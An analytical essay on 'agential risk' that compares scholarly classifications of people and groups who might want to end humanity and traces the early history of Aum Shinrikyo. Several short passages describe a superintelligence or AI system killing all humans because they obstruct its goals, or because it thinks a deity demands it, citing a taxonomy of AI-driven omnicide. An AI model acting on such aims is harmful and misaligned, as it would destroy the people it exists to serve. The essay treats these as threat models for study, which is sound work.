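# Who would want to end humanity? Agential risk and the classification of omnicidal people and groups

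## What is agential risk, and what counts as wanting to end humanity?

Agential risk is the part of existential risk that comes from the agents who might cause a catastrophe, rather than from the tools they would use. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe damage to humanity's prospects. The philosopher Émile Torres proposed agential risk as a field of study in 2016, centered on the question of who would destroy the world if the means were available. The candidates in the literature include doomsday sects, extreme environmentalists, lone killers and some moral idealists.

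Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the wider idea of existential risk its present form. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they reach and whether the victims can recover. For example, a stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning they would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

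People could therefore survive an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) lists four classes of catastrophe, of which extinction is only one. Another is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches the level of technology it could have achieved, because civilisation collapses for good, levels off, or keeps collapsing and rebuilding. In the other two, humanity reaches that level but then squanders or loses what it has gained. Torres uses a simpler division into extinction and stagnation, and illustrates stagnation with the whole species living forever as North Koreans live today, or as people lived in the Palaeolithic.

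Bostrom quotes a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, since civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years. Even someone who rejects that valuation needs to distinguish extinction from near-extinction when classifying motives, because an attacker who wants 99% of people dead also wants some people alive.

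*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent loss of human control. It insists that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live across the globe in very different circumstances and some may adapt to almost anything. The paper is about causes, but the same distinction applies to intentions. Proof that someone wanted a great disaster does not by itself prove that they wanted human extinction.

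### Weapons and their users

Torres complained that scholars of existential risk had studied the weapons and neglected the people who might use them. In *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, Torres (2016) singled out Bostrom's 2002 paper, and the criticism is fair. Bostrom classifies ways to go extinct mostly by technology and natural hazard, such as self-replicating nanomachines, nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence, engineered organisms and asteroids. He describes the possible creator of a doomsday virus only as "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic". In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) found that scholars across the field likewise mentioned psychopaths, hate groups and malevolent governments in passing, but wrote almost nothing on how these differ.

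The charge is somewhat overstated. Bostrom did consider motives, if only to leave out "various religious doomsday scenarios" and voluntary extinction as too improbable to list. Superintelligent AI had also received a great deal of attention, although Torres thought that scholars tended to treat it as a technology when it would be an agent. Torres acknowledges that there is good reason to look at the tools first, because humans have changed little in 30,000 years while their technology has changed enormously. But Torres argues that understanding the agents offers other ways to reduce the risk, because a government can then address the person as well as the weapon.

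The central idea is agent-tool coupling. For Torres, anything that can choose its own actions counts as an agent, whatever it is made of, and any technology that could serve an agent's purposes counts as a tool. A dangerous technology causes a catastrophe only when an agent uses it, just as an engineered pandemic requires someone to engineer it. A notice from IEET (2016), the institute that publishes the journal in which *Agential Risks* appeared, compares the situation to having a gun pointed at one's head. To judge the danger, one would want to know about the gun, but also who is holding it and what might make them shoot.

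In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), Torres illustrates the idea by comparing two worlds. World A contains many kinds of weapon capable of destroying everything, and nearly every citizen has access to them. World B contains one such weapon, and only a quarter of the population has access to it. Anyone who considers only the technology will prefer to live in world B. But if peaceniks populate world A and psychopaths populate world B, world A becomes the better choice, even though the weapons are the same.

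The thought experiment shows that we cannot rank two worlds by danger just by counting their weapons. It does not show that agents matter more than tools in the real world, because Torres stipulates the two populations and makes them as different as possible. Real societies are mixed, and their danger depends on how many people would end humanity if they could and what tools those people can get. We cannot learn either from the thought experiment.

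### Terror and error

The citizens of World A would never destroy the world on purpose, but they could do it by accident. Torres therefore adopts a distinction from the astronomer Martin Rees and others between agential terror, which is causing a catastrophe on purpose, and agential error, which is causing one by mistake. A government that misreads its early-warning system and launches its missiles commits an agential error. So does a well-meaning amateur biologist who lets a lethal organism escape. Torres suspects that far more agents could end the world by mistake than would ever do so deliberately, and that wide access to dangerous technology could make error the greater threat.

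The line between terror and error is not always clear. A state might start a war for regional power, misjudge how much destruction the climate can absorb, and cause a nuclear winter that kills everyone. It would have intended the war but not the extinction, which Torres describes as terror sliding into error. A doomsday cult might also have an accident while preparing for its chosen day, and so cause the catastrophe it wanted by mistake.

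In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans. They call it intentional if it results from an intent to kill, even if the intent was to kill only some people. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer is also responsible for unintended victims. In one of their scenarios, a company at war with its own government releases a disease, keeps a vaccine for its staff as a bargaining chip, and loses control of the outcome. They count this as intentional omnicide, whereas Torres would classify it as error because nobody in the company wanted to end humanity.

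In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) also define their subject broadly, as violence by non-state actors that might, intentionally or not, cause extinction or global collapse. Such definitions are useful for studying who is to blame, or everything a security service should worry about. They are too broad for studying who would *want* humanity to end, because they include people who would have been horrified by the result.

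### The doomsday button

To separate the wish to end humanity from the ability to do so, Torres imagines a future in which everyone on Earth has access to a doomsday button, a device that would let one person end humanity at will, and asks who would press it. The button removes all the usual obstacles, including lack of money, skill or time and the risk of arrest. It also removes any need for accomplices. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that a handful of the world's eight billion people want everyone dead, but they point out that any serious attempt would currently be far easier for a group than for one person, and that the group's members would have to share the motive. More people would therefore press the button than pose a threat today.

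What it means to say that somebody "would press the button" depends on what the button does. The essay *who shapes global risk*, which reviews Torres's later work, describes one that kills all humans instantly. In 2016 Torres used the idea more loosely. James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 and wanted people to stop having children, gets a button that sterilises everyone. That would lead to extinction without killing anyone, so it would not be omnicide in the strict sense. Torres expects Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, to use his button to end technological civilisation, with humanity still alive.

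These verdicts are also guesses about dead people, and nobody can check them. Torres finds it plausible that the two teenagers who carried out the Columbine school massacre in 1999 would have pressed the button, and thinks Lee probably would have. The button also tests willingness to act, which is different from belief. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement holds that the Earth would be better off without people, but it rejects violence and coercion as ways to bring that about, so a sincere member would not press the button.

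### The two conditions

In *Agential Risks*, Torres sets out two conditions that an agent must meet to intend human extinction. It must place no value on its own survival after the catastrophe, and it must want every other human on the planet to die. Torres calls this combination "true omnicide".

The condition about survival matters mainly for groups. A single man who killed everyone but himself would still end the species when he died, whereas a sect or regime that spared its own members could continue it. The condition also fits only human agents. An AI system, which Torres counts as an agent, could kill every human being and survive, so it would not have to be suicidal.

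Applied to people, the conditions rule out most of the actors the public fears. States generally want to survive. Torres writes that North Korea's leaders may dream of ruling the world, but a nuclear winter would ruin their hold on any territory they had won. Political terrorists also want their own side to survive the conflict, a goal Torres calls "post-conflict group preservation." The Irish Republican Army wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland, which it could not have done if humanity no longer existed. Al-Qaeda wanted Western forces out of Muslim lands. Anders Breivik, who murdered dozens of people in Norway in 2011, believed he was saving the country from a Muslim takeover. Even suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots share this goal, since they give up their own lives so that their group may live.

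I would not lean on this argument equally hard in every case.

It treats a state as though it had a single mind, yet *who shapes global risk* notes that in the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike and needs no adviser's consent. A regime's interest in surviving therefore protects the rest of us only if the person in command shares it. Torres is also inconsistent about the Islamic State. *Who would destroy the world?* excludes the group because it wants to control the Middle East, while *Agential Risks*, published four months earlier, places it among movements that advocated "something along the lines of omnicide". Excluding it seems more accurate, because the prophecy described in *Agential Risks* includes a victorious Muslim army.

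People and groups excluded from the category can still be dangerous. *who shapes global risk* objects to the whole approach on these grounds, arguing that two countries hold almost 90% of the world's nuclear weapons and that institutions with no wish to ruin the world endanger it far more than isolated people who do wish it. This is a strong point about where the danger lies, but it does not address the question of intent. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, accepts much of the objection and proposes studying both kinds of agent together.

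### A test for omnicidal intent

Torres's conditions, together with the requirement that the end be irreversible, can be used to test any case. A person or group is an omnicidal agent in the full sense if they want all humans dead, including themselves, and want humanity's end to be permanent.

Several aims are easily confused with wanting to end humanity. Torres's 2023 typology separates four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Only the last can qualify. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said that he would press a button and sacrifice himself without hesitation if millions of people would die, but in a world of billions that is a wish for mass death rather than extinction. RISE, a radical environmental group, planned to kill off humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a small band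 of the enlightened, and Kaczynski wanted to end industrial society.

| Aim | All humans dead? | Themselves included? | For good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attack for a political cause | No | Yes | No |
| Mass death (Linkola's remark) | No, millions | Yes | Not stated |
| Purge with chosen survivors (RISE) | All but a few | No | No, the survivors repopulate |
| End of industrial society (Kaczynski) | No | No | The collapse, yes |
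| True omnicide | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Religious belief makes the last column harder to fill in. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe some believers who expect a select few to survive the cataclysm and rebuild, and others who accept that all physical life will end but trust that something immortal will remain. The first group fails the test, but the second can pass it despite believing in an afterlife, because the test concerns living human beings.

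A group's plans for after a catastrophe are often better evidence of whether it wants to end humanity than its rhetoric. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, talked constantly of Armageddon. But *who shapes global risk* recounts that the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the attack and concluded that they expected to survive a nuclear apocalypse and help rebuild the world. Torres surveyed such movements in 2016 and found some sects that sought mass suicide and others that sought something near omnicide, but no notable group that had combined the two aims.

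## How have scholars classified the people who might do it?

Torres's two conditions can be used to tell whether a given person is omnicidal, but they are little help in deciding where to look for one. Scholars have drawn up lists of types for that purpose, though they disagree about whether to sort people by motive, aim, power, or the harm they have already done. Those who start from motive end up studying sects and lone killers, while those who start from power end up studying governments and large companies.

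### Torres's lists of 2016

Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, produced three lists in 2016. In February, Torres named four types: artificial intelligence, suicidal people with a death wish for humanity, ecoterrorists, and apocalyptic religious groups. By August, the list in *Agential Risks* had five: superintelligence, idiosyncratic actors, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists, and rogue states.

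A superintelligence is a machine far more intelligent than humans. Torres thinks such a machine would be more likely to destroy humanity because people stood in the way of another goal than because it hated them. Programmers who deliberately built a hostile machine would also be agential risks, even though the machine would do the killing.

Idiosyncratic actors have private reasons for wanting to destroy humanity or civilisation. Torres models this type on the Columbine killers and Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who lost a long zoning dispute. In 2004, Heemeyer demolished buildings in his town with an armoured bulldozer and then shot himself. Torres suspects this type has more potential members than any other.

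Ecoterrorists in this scheme base their views on biocentrism, the belief that humans have no more intrinsic value than any other creature. Some might want to end humanity so that other species can recover, while others might want only to bring down industrial civilisation. Among religious terrorists, Torres worries most about apocalyptic groups, who see themselves as fighting the final battle of a cosmic war and, unlike political terrorists, care more about the next world than about changing this one.

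Torres includes rogue states on the list because they could cause permanent stagnation. A regime like North Korea's could come to rule the whole planet and never give up power, and a demagogue could do the same by seizing control of a well-meaning world government. Torres does not expect a state to seek extinction, because states want to survive.

The five types are based on different criteria. "Ecoterrorist" and "religious terrorist" describe motives, "rogue state" is a kind of organisation, and "superintelligence" is a kind of being that could have any motive. Torres even imagines a machine that believes God wants it to purify the Earth of people. "Idiosyncratic actor" covers everyone else. A solitary man who wanted to kill everyone for the sake of the forests would fit two of the types. Torres did not intend the list to be exhaustive, so gaps are forgivable, but the overlaps would make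 it hard to count how many people belong to each type.

The list is also very broad, because Torres includes agents who would cause stagnation, even if they do not want anyone dead. These agents hold an ideology that would keep humanity from ever reaching a "posthuman" state, in which technology has raised human abilities beyond their natural limits. Torres therefore includes al-Qaeda, which seeks worldwide Islamic law, and "dominionist" Christians in the United States, who believe that God commands Christians to govern by biblical law. A reader who does not judge humanity's success by whether it becomes posthuman has little reason to study these movements alongside people who want everybody dead.

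In December, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Torres left states off the list of likely culprits and added negative utilitarians, who hold that the only moral aim is to minimize total suffering. A negative utilitarian who destroyed the world would do it out of compassion, unlike the school shooter or the holy warrior. The evidence for this type is also different, because Torres names no negative utilitarian who wanted to kill anyone and relies instead on a 1958 argument by the Scottish philosopher R. N. Smart that the theory seems to call for humanity's destruction. A theory's implications are not evidence that the people who hold it want to act on them. Torres presents the danger as a future one that would arise only if small groups and individuals gained access to weapons that could destroy the world.

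Sorting people by motive is useful in practice because the history of a motive can inform forecasts. Torres expects ecoterrorism to increase as the environment deteriorates, and expects apocalyptic movements to grow as well, since people often turn to such beliefs in crises they cannot solve by ordinary means. Some traditions also attach importance to particular dates. The year 1400 of the Islamic calendar began in 1979, when militants who claimed to have the Mahdi (Islam's end-of-days messianic figure) among them seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca. Torres therefore warns about 2076, which corresponds roughly to the year 1500. These forecasts concern how many people will join such movements and when they will be most excited, not whether the members would want humanity to end.

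### From types to named people

In 2018 Torres published a survey in *Aggression and Violent Behavior* of real people who had wished for the death of humanity or the destruction of civilisation. A companion paper rearranged the earlier types. It kept apocalyptic terrorists, radical ecoterrorists, idiosyncratic actors and superintelligence, put negative utilitarians under a new heading of "misguided" moral actors, and added belligerent extraterrestrials.

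Naming people makes the research easier to check, because a diary or a manifesto is better evidence than a guess about who would end humanity if they could. It also introduces a bias. The philosopher Simon Knutsson pointed out in comments on the survey that a list of people who voiced omnicidal urges leaves out anyone who has them and keeps quiet. The list may also include people who said such things for effect. The survey shows that the wish to end humanity exists and takes several forms, but not how common it is.

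Knutsson also responded to a footnote in which Torres concedes that classical utilitarianism might create an existential risk if someone took it to its extreme. Classical utilitarianism holds that the moral aim is the greatest sum of well-being, with suffering subtracted from happiness. Knutsson thought the main worry was killing. A classical utilitarian might conclude that it would be right to kill everyone now alive in order to spread well-being beyond Earth. That would be omnicide but not an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because intelligent life from Earth would go on and achieve its potential. Knutsson suggested that Torres check whether Torres's own morality also implied that killing everyone would be right.

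Torres counts people as misguided if they reject the long-term, transhumanist conclusions of traditional utilitarianism. The heading "misguided moral actors" therefore assumes one side of a dispute within ethics, and it isn't applied to traditional utilitarianism, which may face the same objection.

### Sorting by aim

The earlier lists classified dangerous agents by who they were and what moved them. In 2023 Torres added the typology of four aims, which sorts agents by what they are trying to bring about. The abstract of the 2018 survey had already mentioned omnicidal, mass genocidal, anti-civilisational and apocalyptic beliefs, but the claim that aims are "largely orthogonal" to motives was new. It means that someone who knows an agent's motive still knows little about its aim. Many agents have only one of the four aims as their ultimate goal, although the aims can go together.

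The table below crosses the four aims with five motives from the literature, and gives one example wherever a reasonably clear one exists.

| Motive | Kill a large part of humanity | Destroy civilisation | Trigger an apocalyptic war | Cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious prophecy | – | – | Aum Shinrikyo | – |
| Defence of nature | RISE | Ted Kaczynski | – | Gaia Liberation Front |
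| Personal hatred | – | – | – | Eric Harris |
| Political ideology | Adolf Hitler | – | – | – |
| Ending suffering | – | – | – | Smart's world-exploder (imaginary) |

The Gaia Liberation Front is a radical environmental group whose manifesto compares humanity to a virus. Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine killers, wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind. The philosopher Smart's benevolent world-exploder, who destroys humanity out of compassion, is hypothetical, and the table includes him only because no real example is available.

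The table gives Torres's claim some support. People who wanted to defend nature pursued three different aims, so calling someone an "ecoterrorist" does not tell us whether they want humanity dead. People also want extinction for quite different reasons. But motive does rule some aims out, so Torres's claim needs the word "largely". Someone who wanted to end suffering would have no reason to kill half of humanity, because the survivors would go on suffering, probably more than before. A political movement needs people left alive to govern.

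Most of the cells are empty, which may only mean that the combinations are rare. Heemeyer's grudge was against one town, though a more generous reader could put him under personal hatred and the destruction of civilisation, since Torres offers him as a model of somebody who might attempt it.

Knowing an agent's aim is often more useful than knowing its motive for predicting what it would avoid. Torres noted in the *Bulletin* article that a negative utilitarian would want a method with a high chance of killing everyone, and would avoid one that left more people suffering. Someone who shared Kaczynski's goals would want to leave the natural world intact. RISE planned to repopulate the Earth, so it had no use for a catastrophe that would make the planet uninhabitable, as Kallenborn and Ackerman point out.

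Even specialists can easily get a person's aim wrong. *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, includes a summary of a talk that Torres gave in 2023. According to the summary, Hitler, Stalin and Mao were responsible for the largest mass killings in history but did not want to end all human life. It gives Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, as an example of someone who did. But Asahara hoped to provoke a nuclear Armageddon that a few of the faithful would survive, so by Torres's own conditions he belongs with those who want an apocalyptic war.

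### Beliefs that could unite a group

Kallenborn and Ackerman also sort by motive, but they focus on what could hold a group together. People join violent movements for many reasons, including family obligation, romance and thrills. The two assume that few if any of these would lead someone to accept the destruction of the world, so the members would need to share an ideology. They propose three candidate ideologies.

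- **Cathartic utopianism** is the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. Kallenborn and Ackerman find it in extreme interpretations of most major religions, in new religious movements, and in some groups that expect extraterrestrials to save them.
- **Extreme environmentalism** is the belief that humankind, or at least its civilisation, must go so that other life can flourish. It draws on deep ecology, a philosophy that rejects the idea that humans are at the centre of things and gives other living beings, and sometimes rocks and rivers, a value of their own.
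- **Strong negative utilitarianism** is their name for negative utilitarianism in the form that could lead to Smart's world-exploder, for whom ending all human life would be an act of altruism.

Kallenborn and Ackerman's types overlap considerably with Torres's but leave out idiosyncratic actors. They are mainly concerned with groups and see no need to classify the reasons of individuals, which could be almost anything. They also define cathartic utopianism by the structure of the belief rather than its religious content. This seems an improvement on "religious terrorist", because many violent believers have no interest in the end of the world, and a movement could in principle preach purification through destruction without believing in a god.

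The amount of evidence varies widely among the three ideologies. Cathartic utopianism has had organisations, weapons programmes and victims. The evidence for extreme environmentalism includes RISE, some manifestos and a 1989 article in the *Earth First! Journal* that called for research into a virus to eliminate humanity. Kallenborn and Ackerman acknowledged in 2023 that no violent group or individual had explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism as a platform. The nearest case since then is the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, which commentators connect with efilism, the view that all sentient life should end. But efilism is a separate doctrine, and one bombing does not show that the belief could unite an organisation.

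Even the best-documented category contains a doubtful example. Kallenborn and Ackerman say that cathartic utopians are dangerous only if they believe they must bring on the catastrophe themselves, because the more passive ones simply prepare for it. Yet their examples include Heaven's Gate, which did not try to cause the catastrophe it expected. Thirty-nine of its members killed themselves in 1997 because they believed a spacecraft would collect them before the Earth was "recycled".

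### Superpowers, blackmailers and the number of agents

Torres's list of five types soon prompted a much longer one. In *The map of agents which may create x-risks*, the researcher Alexey Turchin added superpowers, because he thought they had created most of the global risks of the twentieth century, and corporations, because they lead the development of advanced AI. He also added people who might build a doomsday weapon to blackmail the world, perhaps with good intentions, and people who might risk civilisation for their own benefit by running dangerous experiments. The map even includes the community that works to prevent existential risks, because it might overlook an obvious danger, cause a smaller catastrophe to prevent a larger one, or publish an idea that inspires a terrorist.

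Turchin colours the agents according to whether they exist, whether they are willing, and whether they have the means:

- Red is for agents who exist and already have the technology to destroy humanity, such as superpowers and "arrogant scientists".
- Yellow is for those who exist and want to end the world but lack the technology.
- Green is for those who do not exist but whose values would be logically consistent, such as the doomsday blackmailers.
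- Blue is for those who will become dangerous only after some great technological advance, such as children with home biology kits.

Many agents fit none of these descriptions, and Turchin leaves them white.

Turchin usefully separates will from means, which none of Torres's lists does systematically. But Turchin's examples of agents with the will, coloured yellow, are poor. They are the Islamic State, which wants to rule, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which rejects violence. Neither meets Torres's conditions for an omnicidal agent, so the colour that should matter most to a study of omnicide has no sound example.

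Turchin also raises a more serious difficulty. He argues that as technology spreads, smaller and smaller actors will acquire dangerous tools, until millions of people have biology laboratories at home. The number of agents with risky technology will then matter instead of their exact motives. A calculation in Torres's *Bulletin* article supports this. Suppose that 500 people each have a doomsday button and a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one person presses the button in a decade is 1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

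The formula gives the same result whether the presses are accidental or deliberate, so with enough agents even a very rare motive becomes dangerous. Even a perfect classification of motives would therefore be of limited use in a world with millions of buttons. Motives still matter because they help to determine *p*, and Turchin accepts that if society cannot control the technology, it could still try to influence the people.

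Critch and Tsimerman's scheme is tidier because it leaves out motives. They ask only whether the killing was intended and, if so, whether a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system intended it. Every possible omnicide driven by AI fits at least one of their categories, which neither Torres nor Turchin can claim for their own lists. But the scheme puts a government that kills for territory in the same category as one that kills for religion.

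### Kemp's "Agents of Doom"

Luke Kemp, a scholar at the University of Cambridge, objects to looking for would-be destroyers at all. In "Agents of Doom", a 2021 BBC article, Kemp blamed existential risk on the powerful groups that create the hazards. In a line quoted by CSER, Cambridge's research centre on existential risk, Kemp traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to a single source, "secretive, unchecked, power".

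In remarks quoted in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, Kemp names the groups as the military-industrial complex, big tech and the fossil fuel industry. Kemp insists that humanity as a whole did not create these threats and that human nature is not to blame. Responsibility is concentrated, with around 100 producers accounting for most carbon dioxide emissions, six countries holding 80% of the world's fossil fuel reserves, and 28 companies making and maintaining the American nuclear arsenal.

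Kemp classifies people and groups by how responsible we would hold them if a global catastrophe had already happened. Those most responsible may not have wanted it. An oil company wants profits and a nuclear state wants security, and both would lose everything if humanity died out. Kemp calls such corporations "psychopathic" to describe how they behave, without claiming that they want anyone to die.

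This explains where today's risk comes from more convincingly than a list of cults does, because no sect has built anything comparable to a superpower's nuclear arsenal. However, the term "agents of doom" has become looser with use. In ZME Science's *Self-termination is most likely*, Kemp applies it to algorithms as well as corporations, and singles out Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping as embodiments of the same traits. As a remedy, he proposes less domination, including a cap on extreme wealth. The Stanford summary uses the term for people who explicitly set out to kill vast numbers, which is nearly the opposite of what Kemp meant. Used this broadly, the term is no longer much help in deciding whom to watch.

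Different people can also be to blame for a hazard and for the catastrophe it causes. If an employee stole something from a weapons laboratory and used it to kill everyone, Kemp would be right that the laboratory made the crime possible, but we would still need to explain why the employee committed it.

### Malevolent leaders and fanatics

A third body of work deals with powerful people who have terrible intentions but do not want humanity to end. In 2020 David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued that researchers should pay attention to malevolent people in power, meaning those high in Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Hitler and Stalin, who each had a state to act through, are the obvious examples. When a reader later asked about the number of omnicidal people, one of the two authors replied that they were of less interest than people who would make the long-term future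 worse if they gained influence, because the second group is plausibly much larger.

Althaus and several colleagues have since shifted the emphasis from personality to belief. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, they define a fanatic by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. The most dangerous people have all three. A Nazi who lacked certainty could still change his mind, and even the most hateful beliefs do nothing on their own if the believer will not use violence.

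To support the argument, they counted events of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. They found 116, which together killed 266 million people, and the ten worst caused 68% of those deaths. They judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of those ten. The exceptions are the Congo under Leopold II of Belgium, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to geopolitical competition. They attribute 69% of deaths to fanatical actors and 16% to non-fanatical ones. Totalitarian regimes account for 60% of deaths and democracies for less than 3%.

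These figures depend on many judgment calls, as Althaus and colleagues admit. They are not historians, they made the classifications themselves, and they split the Second World War into three entries, which affects the count of eight in ten. They also excluded accidental famines and epidemics because they think deliberate killing reveals more about what people want. Still, overturning the conclusion that fanatics were responsible for most of the deaths would take a lot of reclassification.

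One reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that the Mongols needed no ideology to commit atrocities, since they did not think their enemies evil and merely wanted an empire. By this reasoning, a world without fanatics would have avoided Hitler but still had Genghis Khan. An appendix to the essay replies that Genghis Khan may have believed the supreme deity had ordained a great destiny for him. This reply is weak because a sense of destiny is common among conquerors and falls well short of the essay's definition of fanaticism. The objection shows that large-scale killing does not require fanaticism, but it does not change the essay's figures for the period since 1800.

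The more important limitation is that none of these regimes was trying to kill everyone. A record of past atrocities can only include events that left survivors, so it is a poor guide to the danger from people who want to leave no survivors. Althaus and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They worry that fanatics could use advanced AI to impose their values permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people survived.

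They also describe a wish that fits none of Torres's four aims. In a survey of 1,084 people, they asked whether humanity should create hell, if it does not exist, to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan agreed, chose "forever" again in a separate question, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey the figure was between 19% and 25%. Agreeing with a survey question does not mean that someone wants to build such a place, and a sample of this size gives only a rough figure for each country. But someone who did want to build it would need the victims alive, so a researcher looking for omnicidal intent would miss that person.

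### What a study of malice leaves out

Torres replies to Kemp that the two approaches belong together, because humanity will have to deal with both would-be destroyers and the institutions that produce the hazards. Agent-tool coupling is a good reason to agree, since Kemp's institutions make most of the tools and Torres's omnicidal agents are among the people who might misuse them. A government that restricted dangerous technology would reduce the risk from both.

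Classifying malicious motives is of little use against accidents, which almost any kind of agent could cause. For example, knowing whether a laboratory technician is religious or an environmentalist would not help predict a leak.

It also misses recklessness, which does not fit well under either terror or error. A company that sells a product it knows might cause a disaster does not want the disaster, but would not be causing it by mistake either. The fossil fuel industry, for example, knew about global warming for decades. Turchin's map is better here because it lists risk-taking as a separate kind of behaviour, alongside error and terror. Much of what Kemp describes would count as risk-taking.

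Finally, an omnicidal person might hold a position inside a powerful institution, such as president or senior weapons scientist, without sharing the institution's interest in surviving. Althaus and Baumann come closest to covering this case, recommending research into how to detect malevolent people and keep them from gaining power. They were concerned with tyrants, but some high-security biological laboratories already screen their staff in a similar way to guard against a single dangerous employee.

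## Do apocalyptic religious groups want everyone dead?

Apocalyptic religious groups are the best-documented candidates to commit omnicide, because several have killed people and left sermons and books explaining why. In most of these texts, the faithful live through the catastrophe or go on to something better. Aum Shinrikyo planned shelters for its own members while making weapons to use on everyone else.

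The belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make room for a better one is very old. Kallenborn and Ackerman call it cathartic utopianism, and in an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, they find versions of it in the Book of Revelation, the Norse myth of Ragnarok and the Zoroastrian belief in Frashokereti, the final renewal of the world. This belief can remove restraints that hold back other violent movements. Torres quotes the terrorism researchers Jessica Stern and J. M. Berger, who argue that apocalyptic groups do not worry about offending political supporters because they believe they are fighting the last battle.

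Expecting the end of the world is common and nearly always peaceful. In a 2010 poll that Torres cites, 41% of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. In 2012, 83% of people polled in Afghanistan expected the Mahdi, Islam's messiah, to return in their lifetime. The danger comes from believers who decide they must act rather than wait.

Even these activists often plan only to start the process, and expect God or the great powers to finish it. Such a sect can aim at a single battle or war, and its members may never have to decide whether they want everyone dead.

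### Asahara's doctrine

Aum began as a yoga class. Shoko Asahara, a partially sighted acupuncturist born Chizuo Matsumoto, opened a training centre in Tokyo in 1984 with about fifteen followers. The next year he told an occult magazine that he could levitate. He also claimed that the Hindu god Shiva had appointed him to lead the armies of the gods and build an ideal society called Shambhala. *In the Wake of Aum* (Shimazono, 1995) traces this vision to a Buddhist text, the *Kalacakra Tantra*, in which the king of Shambhala returns as a messiah and defeats the infidels in a final war.

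The doctrine therefore included a final war almost from the start, but Asahara at first promised to prevent one. In 1987 and 1988 he taught that the world was heading towards nuclear war, and that Aum could prevent it by bringing enough people to enlightenment. Members planned "Lotus Villages" with their own schools, clinics and farms as the first step in turning Japan, and then the world, into Shambhala. Shimazono notes that such hopes were common among Japan's new religions, and that Aum turned to apocalyptic teaching less than two years later.

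The predictions then became steadily worse. In a 1989 book, Asahara wrote that if Aum produced enough enlightened people, Armageddon would kill no more than a quarter of humanity. He added that his plan was behind schedule and it was already too late to keep the deaths that low. In 1990 he announced that only a very few people, his own followers, would survive. By late 1992 he was telling university audiences that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would kill 90% of city dwellers by the year 2000, and that people would have to become "superhuman" through spiritual training to survive. He also kept moving the final war to an earlier date, from 1999 to 1997 and then to 1995.

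Aum used a second doctrine, *poa*, to justify killing. The word originally meant a ritual that helps a dead person towards a better rebirth. In autumn 1988 a follower named Terayuki Majima died during ascetic training that Asahara had ordered, and Aum's leaders hid the death. When another member, Shuji Taguchi, decided to leave and tell the public, Asahara had him killed. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *AUM SHINRIKYŌ TIMELINE*, a scholarly profile of the sect, Asahara argued that Taguchi would have spent aeons in hell for exposing Aum, so killing him would save him.

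Aum taught that everybody living in the material world was gathering bad karma, so its members could regard killing any outsider as a favour to the victim. This doctrine is the strongest evidence for an omnicidal element in Aum's beliefs. But permission to kill any outsider is different from a plan to kill all of them, and the doctrine gave loyal members no reason to die.

### From the election to the subway

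Aum had already murdered four people by the time it ran for parliament. After killing Taguchi, its members killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer representing the families of followers, and his wife and infant son in November 1989. In February 1990, Asahara and 24 other candidates stood for the lower house. The press ridiculed the campaign, and all of them lost, which Asahara blamed on a conspiracy.

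Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, in *オウム真理教とは* ("What is Aum Shinrikyo?"), treats this defeat as the point when the sect turned to arming itself. It reports that in April 1990 Asahara told senior members that people were piling up bad karma simply by living, and that Aum would therefore *poa* them. The World Religions and Spirituality Project puts more weight on earlier events inside the sect, where Asahara was having members beaten in 1988, before Aum faced any serious outside pressure. The two accounts are compatible, since Aum committed murders before the election to silence particular people and began preparing to kill strangers in large numbers afterwards.

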